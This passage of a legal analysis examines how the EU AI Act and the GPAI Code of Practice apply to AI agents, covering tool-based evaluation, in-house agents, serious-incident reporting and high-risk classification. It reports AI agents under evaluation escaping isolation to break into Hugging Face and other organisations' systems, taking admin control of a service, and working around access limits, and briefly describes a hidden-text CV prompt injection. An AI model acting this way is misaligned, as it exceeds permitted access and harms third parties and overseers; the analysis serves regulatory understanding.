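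Signatories also have to run quicker, lighter tests throughout the model's life, at points they choose themselves. They may tie those points to affordances but don't have to. Under METR's template, a developer runs such tests "before granting the model new tools", after each phase of post-training and before the model runs significant internal operations. If the lab in this example had adopted a similar rule, it would have found out early whether the browser called for a full assessment.

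### When a customer adds the tools

In case B, the start-up connects the browser and the payment service, and the lab changes nothing. The lab might learn of the connection only when it is publicly announced. The Code still applies to the lab, but more loosely.

Before release, the lab must test for integrations it knows of from similar models. After release, Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor the model as part of an AI system only if it provides or deploys that system itself. The lab therefore has no specific duty to monitor the start-up's Venice agent, though it must still gather information about the model's effects in general. Samwald and colleagues suggest collecting user feedback, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy and following up breaches of the lab's terms of use, but none of these methods is compulsory.

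The deadline is also looser. If the start-up's tools materially undermine the lab's case for accepting the risks, the lab must update its report within a reasonable time after it becomes aware of the problem. A browser that gets a full assessment before launch in the lab's own product can therefore reach the public through a customer's product without one.

Measure 5.1 mentions techniques "to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as identifiers for models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. These could help a lab see what its model does in other companies' products. But the measure lists them only as examples of safeguards, so a lab can comply without using any of them if its other safeguards are appropriate. The European Commission cites this passage when it explains how the Code deals with agentic use, which makes the passage sound more binding than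 it is.

Outside researchers may fill part of the gap. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The lab must not retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing if they follow certain conditions. The evaluators could build their own scaffolds and might find dangers the lab had missed, but they usually wouldn't be studying the model in the start-up's scaffold.

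Usage data is probably the better way for a lab to learn about customers' agents. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes how the AI Office raised the idea with signatories on 17 July 2026. The Office presented analysis of real-world use as a way to support monitoring after release and complement testing before it. If a lab noticed a sudden rise in payment calls through its API, it could test the model for that use.

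The Venice agent itself is still not subject to the Code. The lab can meet its duties under Article 55 without testing whether the agent overspends on a hotel, but it needs to know whether its model, with tools like these, could cause harm on a much larger scale.

### What evaluators and labs have published

Article 55 refers to the state of the art, so the duties depend partly on what good evaluators do. A network of public AI safety institutes has already jointly tested agents, in this case models that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports on this exercise, in which the AI Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute says the aim was to improve the science of agent evaluation and work towards common best practices.

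Those practices are still incomplete. After the network met in San Diego in December 2025, UK AISI reported a consensus that evaluators should test AI systems as well as models, but no agreement on how. According to a later UK AISI post, the network has agreed on some more general methods, including how to refine elicitation and what to record in logs. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) observes that much research has focused on models, although people mostly encounter AI through systems built on them.

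A lab could therefore reasonably defend choosing one agent test over another, but it would struggle to argue that testing a model with tools is unusual, because the regulator was already doing it before the Article 55 duties took effect.

The labs' own public documents are less specific. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's safety practices fit the Code and a Californian law. Its definition of loss of control includes a model evading the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This definition was clearly written with agents in mind, since a model without tools has little opportunity to commit theft.

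But a definition does not show how OpenAI tests for the risk. The framework allows for assessments during development and after deployment, based on model evaluations and other sources. OpenAI's July statement, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), mentions extensive testing before release, outside experts and published system cards, which report a model's tests and safeguards. It does not mention agents or the tools and scaffolds the company uses in its tests. An outsider checking whether a lab follows Appendix 3.2 needs those details more than the list of risks.

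The AI Office can obtain such details through Model Reports and formal requests. Uuk notes that when incidents led the European Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission also wanted to know how the two companies had changed their risk assessments.

### Can a voluntary code widen Article 55?

A lab might object that this goes beyond the law, because Article 55(1)(a) requires it to evaluate "the model" and a voluntary document cannot turn that into a duty to test agents. The Code's first objective partly supports this argument by stating that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Under recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, codes also do not create a presumption of conformity. CSET's description of signatories as enjoying a "presumption of conformity" is inconsistent with both texts.

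The objection is correct about many of the details. Article 55 does not specify five business days, five random samples or an update every six months, and it does not make outside evaluators the default. A lab that has not signed the Code can choose other arrangements, provided they achieve what the article requires.

This argument is much less convincing against testing with tools. The article itself requires protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, so the standard rises as evaluation practice improves, even without the Code. Elicitation is part of how evaluators test a model, so when they connect it to a terminal to find out how well it can hack, they are still measuring the model. The requirement therefore supports testing with tools even if, as a lab could argue, it governs only how the lab tests and not what it tests.

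"State of the art" can be read more or less strictly. Samwald and colleagues define it as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what the labs accept as best practice. A lab could argue that the Act means only good current practice, and CSET's observation that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing in 2025 gives that argument some support. Under this narrower meaning, the lab might not have to use the most advanced techniques, but it could not rely on chat-only tests for every risk, because tests with tools were already established.

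The most direct answer is in Article 55(1)(b), which covers risks from the model's use, and agentic use is now common enough for a lab to foresee. If a model could break into railway servers once given a terminal, a lab that had never tested it with one would struggle to show that it had assessed the "possible systemic risks". In its preliminary FAQ, the European Commission also treats agentic use as part of providers' existing risk-management obligations, and cites the Code only as an example of how to put them into practice.

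Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, in a passage METR quotes, providers must also keep assessing and mitigating systemic risks throughout a model's life, including after release. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but recital 114 also calls for continuous assessment. A non-signatory that adds a browser to its model therefore cannot rely only on tests it ran without one.

Article 55 most likely requires a lab to test its model with the kinds of tools and scaffolds that customers or attackers will foreseeably use, when these could create or increase a systemic risk. It does not require the lab to test every agent that its customers build. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the point.

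### Who has signed, and what the others must show

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including several leading labs and some smaller developers for which the safety chapter may never matter. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so the Code's rules on elicitation and updates apply to it as they do to OpenAI and Google, but it must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

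According to the European Commission, a company that signs the Code can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. If a future version contained stricter rules on agents, a lab could decline to sign it, but Article 55 would still apply to that lab.

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information about how they comply. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so this account is first-hand but comes from one side of the process.

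If that is how the Office sees it, the Code is a reference point even for companies that declined to sign it. A non-signatory whose customers use its model in agents should at least be able to state which tools and scaffolds it tested with, why those match foreseeable use and misuse, how it guarded against under-elicitation, and what would cause it to test again. It may use different methods from those in Appendix 3.2. If it tested the model only in a chat window, it will need to explain convincingly why tools would not have changed the result.

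## Agents used in-house or in testing, and what must be reported

Article 55 binds the provider of a model, and under Article 3(3) a company becomes a provider by placing its model on the market. In cases A and B the lab has clearly done this, because customers are using the model. In case C it is unclear, because the lab runs agents only for its own staff. This question mainly interested lawyers until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into other organisations' computers. Whether the two companies had to report these events depends partly on whether the models were on the market.

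### Placing on the market

Under Article 3(9), "placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Article 3(10) defines "making available" as supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

Paragraph 53 of the European Commission's 2025 guidelines gives nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight are ordinary ways of reaching customers, such as an API, a download, a cloud service or a mobile app. In the ninth, a company uses the model only in-house, but for work that is essential to a product or service it offers others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A translation company that trained its own large model and sold only the finished translations would fit this example. So would a bank that used its own model to decide which customers' accounts to freeze.

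The ninth example stretches the definition, because a company that uses its model only internally doesn't supply it to anyone. The Commission's wording comes from recital 97, which exempts purely internal use from the model duties unless it meets one of these two conditions. The guidelines turn that exemption into a rule about when the duties begin. This is somewhat logical, since the exemption would be unnecessary if internal use never triggered the duties.

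Recital 97 gives a firmer basis for covering agents. As in case A, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer puts into service its own system built on that model, which includes supplying the system for the developer's own use in the EU. If a lab gives an in-house coding agent to its engineers in Dublin, the underlying model counts as on the market unless the exemption for internal processes applies. This basis does not apply if all the engineers are in San Francisco, because the lab has not put the agent into service in the EU.

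The exemption is also unavailable for systemic-risk models, which under the same recital should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

### The research exclusion

A lab with an unreleased model has a better defence than the exemption for internal processes. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. Under Article 2(8), the Act also does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before they reach the market.

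Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, reads this exclusion together with the definitions of provider and placing on the market. It concludes that the testing, documentation and incident reporting duties all depend on a release, so they don't cover powerful models that a lab never sells. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Centre for European Policy) also notes that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and that the reporting duty depends on market access.

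On this reading, the word "always" in recital 97 also does not extend the rules to unreleased models. A systemic-risk model is a kind of general-purpose AI model, so if an unreleased model falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model, it cannot be a systemic-risk model. A recital cannot override an article.

But the duty in Article 52(1) to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP can arise before training begins, so lawmakers used the word "provider" for companies that had no model to sell yet. That makes it hard to argue that Chapter V is irrelevant to a model before its launch.

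The research exclusion is harder to apply to agents because they can do research as well as be its subject. Lawmakers presumably had in mind a model that researchers were still training and measuring. Suppose instead that an unreleased model spends six months writing the training code for its successor. The lab could argue that the model is excluded because it is literally "used for" research and development. Recital 97 is stricter and excludes only models used before release for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping. On balance, the exclusion fits research on a model much better than research that a model carries out. The lab would still have an argument under Article 2(8), since writing the training code is part of developing another unreleased model.

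### How far back a model's life goes

The European Commission's guidelines cover a much longer period. Under paragraph 23, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes all the company's later work on the model, before and after release. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies throughout.

The Code follows the same approach. Samwald and colleagues include development before release in the model's lifecycle. Each signatory must write a safety framework that takes account of the models it is developing or using, as well as those it sells. It must have the framework approved within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing that model.

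This can be reconciled with the definitions if the lab intends to sell the model. Suppose a lab starts pre-training in January, tests the model as an agent in April, when it damages another company's server, and releases it in September. By September the lab is the provider of a model with that event in its lifecycle, so the event belongs in its risk assessment. Whether the lab already had to report the damage in April is less certain. The notification rule suggests that Chapter V applied by then, but Article 2(8) suggests that it did not.

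A model's lifecycle depends on its pre-training run, not on product names. A lab might pre-train one large model and develop it into both a public chatbot and an in-house research agent. Under paragraph 23, these are probably two versions of one model, and that model is on the market. A model that the lab pre-trains separately and never sells also has a lifecycle, but that lifecycle includes no release.

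### Agents that write a lab's own code

In case C, the answer depends on which model runs the coding agents.

| Model inside the agents | Is it on the EU market? |
|---|---|
| The model that the lab already sells in the EU | Yes, and the lab's own use is part of its lifecycle |
| A stronger, unreleased version from the same pre-training run | Yes, on the Commission's broad view of a model |
| A separately pre-trained model that the lab plans to sell | Not yet, but the duty to notify applies and its lifecycle has begun |
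| A separately pre-trained model that the lab will never sell | Only through internal use, if that use counts |

The last row is the most contested, and the answer depends largely on what the agents do. If they maintain the software through which customers reach the lab's chatbot, their work may be essential for providing a service. The guidelines do not define "essential", but one possible test is whether the service would fail if the lab switched the agents off. If engineers could take over the work within a week, the agents look merely convenient. After two years, though, the agents may have written so much of the code that no engineer could maintain it without them. The same use would then have become essential, even though no one had decided that it should.

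The case for the research exclusion is strongest when the agents only run experiments for the next model. A lab therefore has the fewest duties for a model that it pre-trains separately, uses only for research and never sells, even if it is the lab's most capable model.

### New agents on older models

Article 111(3) of the Act also gives companies until 2 August 2027 to comply for general-purpose AI models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. In paragraph 109 of its guidelines, the European Commission extends this to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so the later deadline can also cover an update released in 2026 if it descends from an old pre-training run.

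Suppose that in May 2025 a lab released a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. In June 2026, it spends another 6 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning with tools and launches a coding agent built on the result. The second stage used more compute than the first, and the agent can do things the original model could not. In the Commission's view, the agent still runs on the same model, so the lab has until August 2027 to comply.

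If an independent company had made the same change, it would have used one and a half times the original compute, far above the Commission's threshold of one third. It would normally have become the provider of a modified model, first released in 2026, and the duties would have applied at once. The Commission sets no such threshold for when the original developer's changes make a model count as new.

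Article 111(3) does not settle whether this generous reading is right. A court could rule that a version first supplied in 2026 was not on the market in 2025. Article 111(2), the parallel rule for older high-risk systems, ends the special treatment when a system's design changes significantly. Article 111(3) has no such condition, perhaps because lawmakers wanted a more lenient rule for models or overlooked the point.

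The extra time applies only to the model, not to agents built on it. If the start-up in case B launches the Venice agent in late 2026 on a model from 2024, the agent must meet the transparency rules immediately, but the lab may have no enforceable duty to test the model or report incidents until August 2027. Labs rarely publish which of their releases share a pre-training run, so the start-up would struggle to tell which rules applied to its supplier.

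### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) creates a duty to track, document and report serious incidents. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

The definition is in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

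- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU rules meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. One such term, "irreversible", matters for agents. If an agent shuts down a railway's control centre for three days and the operator then restores everything, the disruption is serious but arguably not irreversible.

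The definition also refers to an AI system, while Article 55 is about models. The European Commission addresses this in paragraph 103 of its guidelines by applying the list of harms to any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose AI model. It also adds a category that is not in Article 3(49), namely serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. These include cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which someone steals the model's parameters or the model itself copies them out.

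It is unclear whether this category includes a model's attack on someone else. The Commission derives the category partly from the duty to protect the model, which suggests attacks on the lab, and partly from the duty to mitigate systemic risk, which suggests attacks by the model as well. The Code is clearer, because Samwald and colleagues ask whether the involvement of the signatory's model led to the breach, which plainly covers an agent that breaks into another company.

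### Two, five, ten or fifteen days

The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The Code sets deadlines in days, which run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
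| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The deadlines are in calendar days, and they also apply if the lab only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. The Code allows exceptions in exceptional circumstances. Labs have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading while the lab writes its report.

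The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the lab's response. A full analysis of the causes can follow later. The lab must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

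In case B, the deadline can start very late, because the lab may first learn from a newspaper that the start-up's agent caused the harm. Samwald and colleagues expect signatories to look for reports of such incidents in police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell their customers about any direct reporting channels. Article 55 does not require the start-up to use those channels. Article 73 sets a separate duty for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the Venice agent is not high-risk.

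### Near misses

A near miss is a situation that could have led to a serious incident but did not. Suppose an agent sends a command that would permanently wreck a railway's signalling equipment. The lab has two days to report if the equipment executes the command, but no deadline if a safety mechanism rejects it, even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

The difference comes from the Act's binding text, which requires reports on serious incidents (Article 55(1)(c)) and defines those incidents by their results (Article 3(49)). A voluntary code could have asked signatories to report near misses too, but a small team in Brussels would then have to find the important ones among a great many reports.

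Samwald and colleagues instead make near misses part of the lab's own risk management. Signatories must consider them when identifying systemic risks. A lab may also have to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report after a near miss. Reports on serious incidents must mention any connected pattern of near misses. As the Code's drafters point out, the relevant information is often scattered or overwritten by the time a lab learns of an incident, so starting to collect it then would be too late.

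The reporting system is weak because the AI Office usually learns of a pattern only after someone has been harmed, and because the lab itself judges whether an event must be reported.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for material that would help them solve their test tasks.

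Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a customer's account at another service and an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it replaced the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the event the most severe of its kind that it has found.

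Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling, although the tested version had fewer safeguards than the commercial one. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was a research model that a few OpenAI staff used internally and that the company did not intend to release.

The case for a duty to report is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol. DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, argued that OpenAI had to report serious incidents because Sol was a released product available in Europe. The research exclusion covers models only before release, and the Commission considers a version with fewer safeguards to be the same model. Both points weaken the defence OpenAI could raise, that it was only testing the model.

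Sol's agents ran code on a production machine at Hugging Face and copied private data. This seems enough for the "involvement" that the Code requires, though OpenAI could also say that Sol's part was minor because it was smaller than the research model's. The transition rule would help OpenAI only if Sol descended from a model that was on the EU market before August 2025.

If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a good argument that it did not have to report the incident. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work. There are three ways to argue that they do.

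The first relies on the pre-training run. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. If both came from the same run, the Commission could treat them as one model. OpenAI applied a different test to another internal model, which attacked the company's own systems on 19 July. It calls that model distinct from Astra, a planned release in the same family, because the two had different post-training. Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, different post-training by the same company does not create a new model.

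Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Although the agents did reach the real world, their unplanned escape hardly fits Article 3(57), which defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory.

The third argument is that the model affected the rights of people in the EU, so its internal use would count as placing it on the market under paragraph 53. But that paragraph refers to internal processes, and a break-in at another company is hard to describe as one. Of the three arguments, only the one about the pre-training run looks strong, and it depends on a fact that OpenAI would have to supply.

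Even with Sol on the market, Article 3(49) does not clearly cover the harm in this event. Nobody died, and Hugging Face did not suffer an irreversible disruption. The damage might count as serious harm to property, or as an infringement of fundamental-rights rules if the agents obtained personal data. The event fits much more easily as a serious cybersecurity breach, but that category comes from the guidelines and the Code, which are not binding.

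OpenAI had signed the Code, which committed it to the five-day deadline. It found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, so the initial report was due by Saturday 25 July. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, say the company did inform the AI Office. They consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more doubtful about the duty to report. OpenAI owed a report under the Code because of Sol. It probably owed one under the Act alone too, but it could have contested that.

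On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents under evaluation had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's deadline for reporting it was 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face's production systems began. If it was a near miss, or if only the research model was involved, OpenAI had no deadline to meet. The AI Office would have learned from a report that the isolation had already failed once, though this might not have prevented the attack.

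In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a later discovery known as the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

### Claude on real websites

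After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected.

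The fourth case, which tests the lifecycle rule, happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic later released. The research exclusion may have applied at the time of the break-in. But Anthropic discovered it in August, when the model was on the market, and in the Commission's view the early version was part of that model. The Code's five-day reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of the breach, so if the breach was serious, the period began in August.

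*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes behaviour that Anthropic rates as significantly less severe than in the four earlier cases, with minimal real-world impact. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

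Anthropic's account covers both evaluations and internal use and calls the model only "Claude", so whether the model was already on the market has to be determined for each case. If it was, the research exclusion would not protect Anthropic. But Article 55 applies only to systemic-risk models, so Anthropic would not have to report even serious harm caused by a smaller model outside that class.

Whether a report was due depends on how severe each case was. The location of the websites doesn't matter, because Article 55(1)(c) contains no geographical limit. By Anthropic's account, nobody suffered any of the harms listed in Article 3(49). Running commands on someone else's server could be a cybersecurity breach, but the guidelines and the Code cover only serious breaches. If Anthropic's assessment of the impact is right, probably none of the October cases had to be reported.

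That condition matters because the harm from a wrongly submitted form depends on what the recipient does with it. Suppose an agent sends a false tip through a police website. The tip does little damage if officers discard it, but an innocent person might become a suspect if a detective follows it up. Under the Code, a lab would have to consider the discarded tip in its risk assessment if it counts as a near miss, but would not have to report it separately to the AI Office. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office did question both OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins.

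## What the agent itself owes as an AI system

The lab is responsible for the model, and the company that puts its name on the finished agent is responsible for the system. Most of that company's duties apply only if the system is high-risk. The Act classifies systems mainly by the use their providers intend, so autonomy alone does not make a system high-risk. For example, the Venice agent could run unattended for a week without being high-risk, even though a simple program that ranks school applicants is.

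### Intended purpose and Annex III

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The evidence for it is the provider's instructions, advertisements, sales statements and technical documentation for the product.

Under Article 6, this purpose can make a system high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to check that product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list within each area is exhaustive and often narrow. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification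 of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list includes an agent that scores a person's creditworthiness but not one that assesses only companies.

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or only prepares for a later assessment. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits such as reliability or performance at work. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

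Many agents ask a person to confirm before they act, but this does not take them out of the high-risk class. In the European Commission's view, human involvement does not change a system's purpose. At most, it can help show that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work.

### A product with no fixed purpose

This test suits software built for one job. An office assistant with a browser, a mailbox and a code interpreter can draft a menu and assess a loan application, and its provider may not have thought of either use. Read literally, Article 3(12) would give providers a reason to be vague, because a provider that named no sensitive use would count as having intended none, however capable its product.

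The European Commission tries to prevent this in paragraph 12 of the draft. If a provider presents its system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. The system is then high-risk, in particular if such uses are feasible and foreseeable given its abilities. A provider cannot exclude hiring through a line in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use. DLA Piper considers this in effect a presumption that may be hard to rebut, because many providers advertise general-purpose products for recruitment or legal research.

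The presumption is convincing for an assistant advertised for "any office task", because hiring is an office task. It is weaker if the provider has simply not mentioned hiring. Article 25(1)(c) covers anyone who repurposes a general-purpose AI system that was not high-risk, so lawmakers expected such systems to exist. Under the draft, the only broadly marketed systems that were not high-risk would be those whose providers had carefully excluded the uses in Annex III. A provider that had never mentioned hiring could argue before the Court of Justice that only the uses it specified count under Article 3(12).

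DLA Piper also claims that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose. This conflicts with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended by the provider. However, the user's actions can make them a provider under Article 25.

None of this is settled, because the draft guidelines are not binding. The consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final guidelines were due by the end of the year, but the European Commission's page still has only the draft.

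### Sorting 300 job applications

Suppose a manager at a furniture maker in Graz asks the company's AI office assistant to pick the best twenty of 300 applicants for a sales job. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment and selection, including analysing and filtering applications. In the draft, the European Commission considers it enough that a system appreciably influences the choice, for example by producing a shortlist, even if a recruiter can override every ranking. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply, because picking the best applicants means evaluating them, and probably profiling them too.

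The use is therefore high-risk. How the seller presented the assistant determines whether it was already a high-risk product when the furniture maker bought it.

| What the seller tells customers | Is the product high-risk under the draft? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| It handles any office task | Yes | The seller |
| The terms exclude hiring, but a demonstration video shows it ranking CVs | Yes | The seller |
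| All materials clearly exclude hiring and the other uses in Annex III | No | Possibly the furniture maker, if it uses the assistant for hiring anyway |
| It only schedules interviews and acknowledges applications | No, because of the exemption | The seller, but only to document and register the exemption |

In the first two rows, the furniture maker is a deployer. Under Article 26, it must follow the seller's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the assistant, retain the logs it controls and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system.

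The same request can lead an agent to do either exempt or high-risk work. The European Commission gives examples of hiring software that can be exempt: a system that organises CVs in a searchable database, one that checks a lawyer's bar membership and one that schedules interviews. A system that labels candidates "high fit" or "low fit" cannot be exempt. Conventional software does one of these things by design, whereas an agent told to "organise the applications" chooses its own steps and might file them by date one day and by suitability the next. Yet its provider has to classify it before selling it, when no customer has given it any instructions. A provider that wants the exemption would be wise to limit the agent through its scaffold, for instance by giving it no tool that can score applicants or reorder the list.

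### The duties of a high-risk agent's provider

Once the postponed rules apply to hiring in December 2027, the seller of a high-risk office assistant will have to meet Chapter III's requirements before putting it on the market.

Under Article 9, the seller must run a risk management process throughout the product's life. The process must consider the intended use and foreseeable misuse, which under Article 3(13) can also result from interaction with other AI systems. Before release, the seller must test the whole agent, including the scaffold, against metrics set in advance. In the Graz example, the seller should check whether the assistant marks down applicants with career breaks, and whether its rankings change when the same 300 files arrive in a different order.

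Article 15's cybersecurity requirement covers attempts by outsiders to manipulate the system. For this assistant, the obvious attack is a CV with a line of invisible white text telling the model to put the applicant first. Article 15 also requires suitable accuracy and robustness, but accuracy is hard to define for a job with forty steps and no single correct answer. The assistant might read every CV correctly and still email the wrong people. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that the Act's performance measures fit agents poorly, and that robustness comes closest to the real concern.

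Article 12 requires automatic logs. A log that recorded only the final shortlist would be of little use, because an investigator would need to know which files the agent opened, what its memory contained and which tools it called. In *Boiling the Frog*, a paper on testing office agents, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue that logs should make it possible to spot a harmful sequence of steps even if each step looked reasonable. Providers and deployers must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

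Article 14's human oversight requirement is probably the hardest to reconcile with the point of buying an agent. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting its output out of habit, override it and stop it. If the assistant processes 300 applications in four minutes and emails 280 rejections, a person will usually be too late to stop it. The seller could make the assistant wait for approval before it sends anything, but a manager who approves 280 emails with one click provides little oversight, and if the manager has to read every file, the agent is of little benefit. *Regulating AI Agents* also finds the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

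For hiring systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to confirm that the system complies. The provider has few official standards to rely on so far. According to the European Parliament's research service, the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

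### When the user becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer or another company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. The third row of the table is an example of the last condition, because the furniture maker uses the assistant for hiring although the seller has excluded that use.

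It is unclear whether a single prompt can change a system's intended purpose. The definition refers to the provider's written materials, and a manager who types a request does not change the instructions for use. The argument that the purpose has changed is much stronger if the furniture maker sets up a permanent hiring workflow, gives it access to the applicants' mailbox and tells its recruiters to use it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle what counts as a change of purpose.

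The furniture maker would need a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it did not write. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to cooperate and supply the necessary information, but not if that provider has clearly specified that no one may turn its system into a high-risk one. The clear exclusion that keeps the provider out of the high-risk class therefore also frees it from helping. An employer in this position would do better to choose a product sold for hiring, because complying alone would be close to impossible.

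### When an agent changes itself

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

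Agents can change without training or new code. After a few weeks in Graz, the assistant's memory might contain a note that the manager prefers applicants from nearby towns, which would shift its rankings. If the seller had planned for such notes, tested their effect and set limits on them, this would be a foreseen change. If the seller had not, and the note led the assistant to disadvantage applicants of foreign origin, the change could well count as a substantial modification. The same is true if the assistant writes itself a tool that searches applicants' social media accounts.

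Article 25(1)(b) covers modifications by a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party, and an agent is none of these. If the product changes itself without a customer's request, the seller should remain the provider and be responsible for the new assessment. A deployer that told the assistant to build the social media tool would more plausibly count as the modifier.

Bisconti and colleagues argue that when an agent edits the file containing its own operating limits, the edit may count as a substantial modification. That is reasonable if the file is part of the agent, such as a list of the tools it may call without approval. But much of what an office agent edits belongs to the customer. Deleting the approval step from the furniture maker's purchasing policy may do serious damage, but it doesn't change the AI system.

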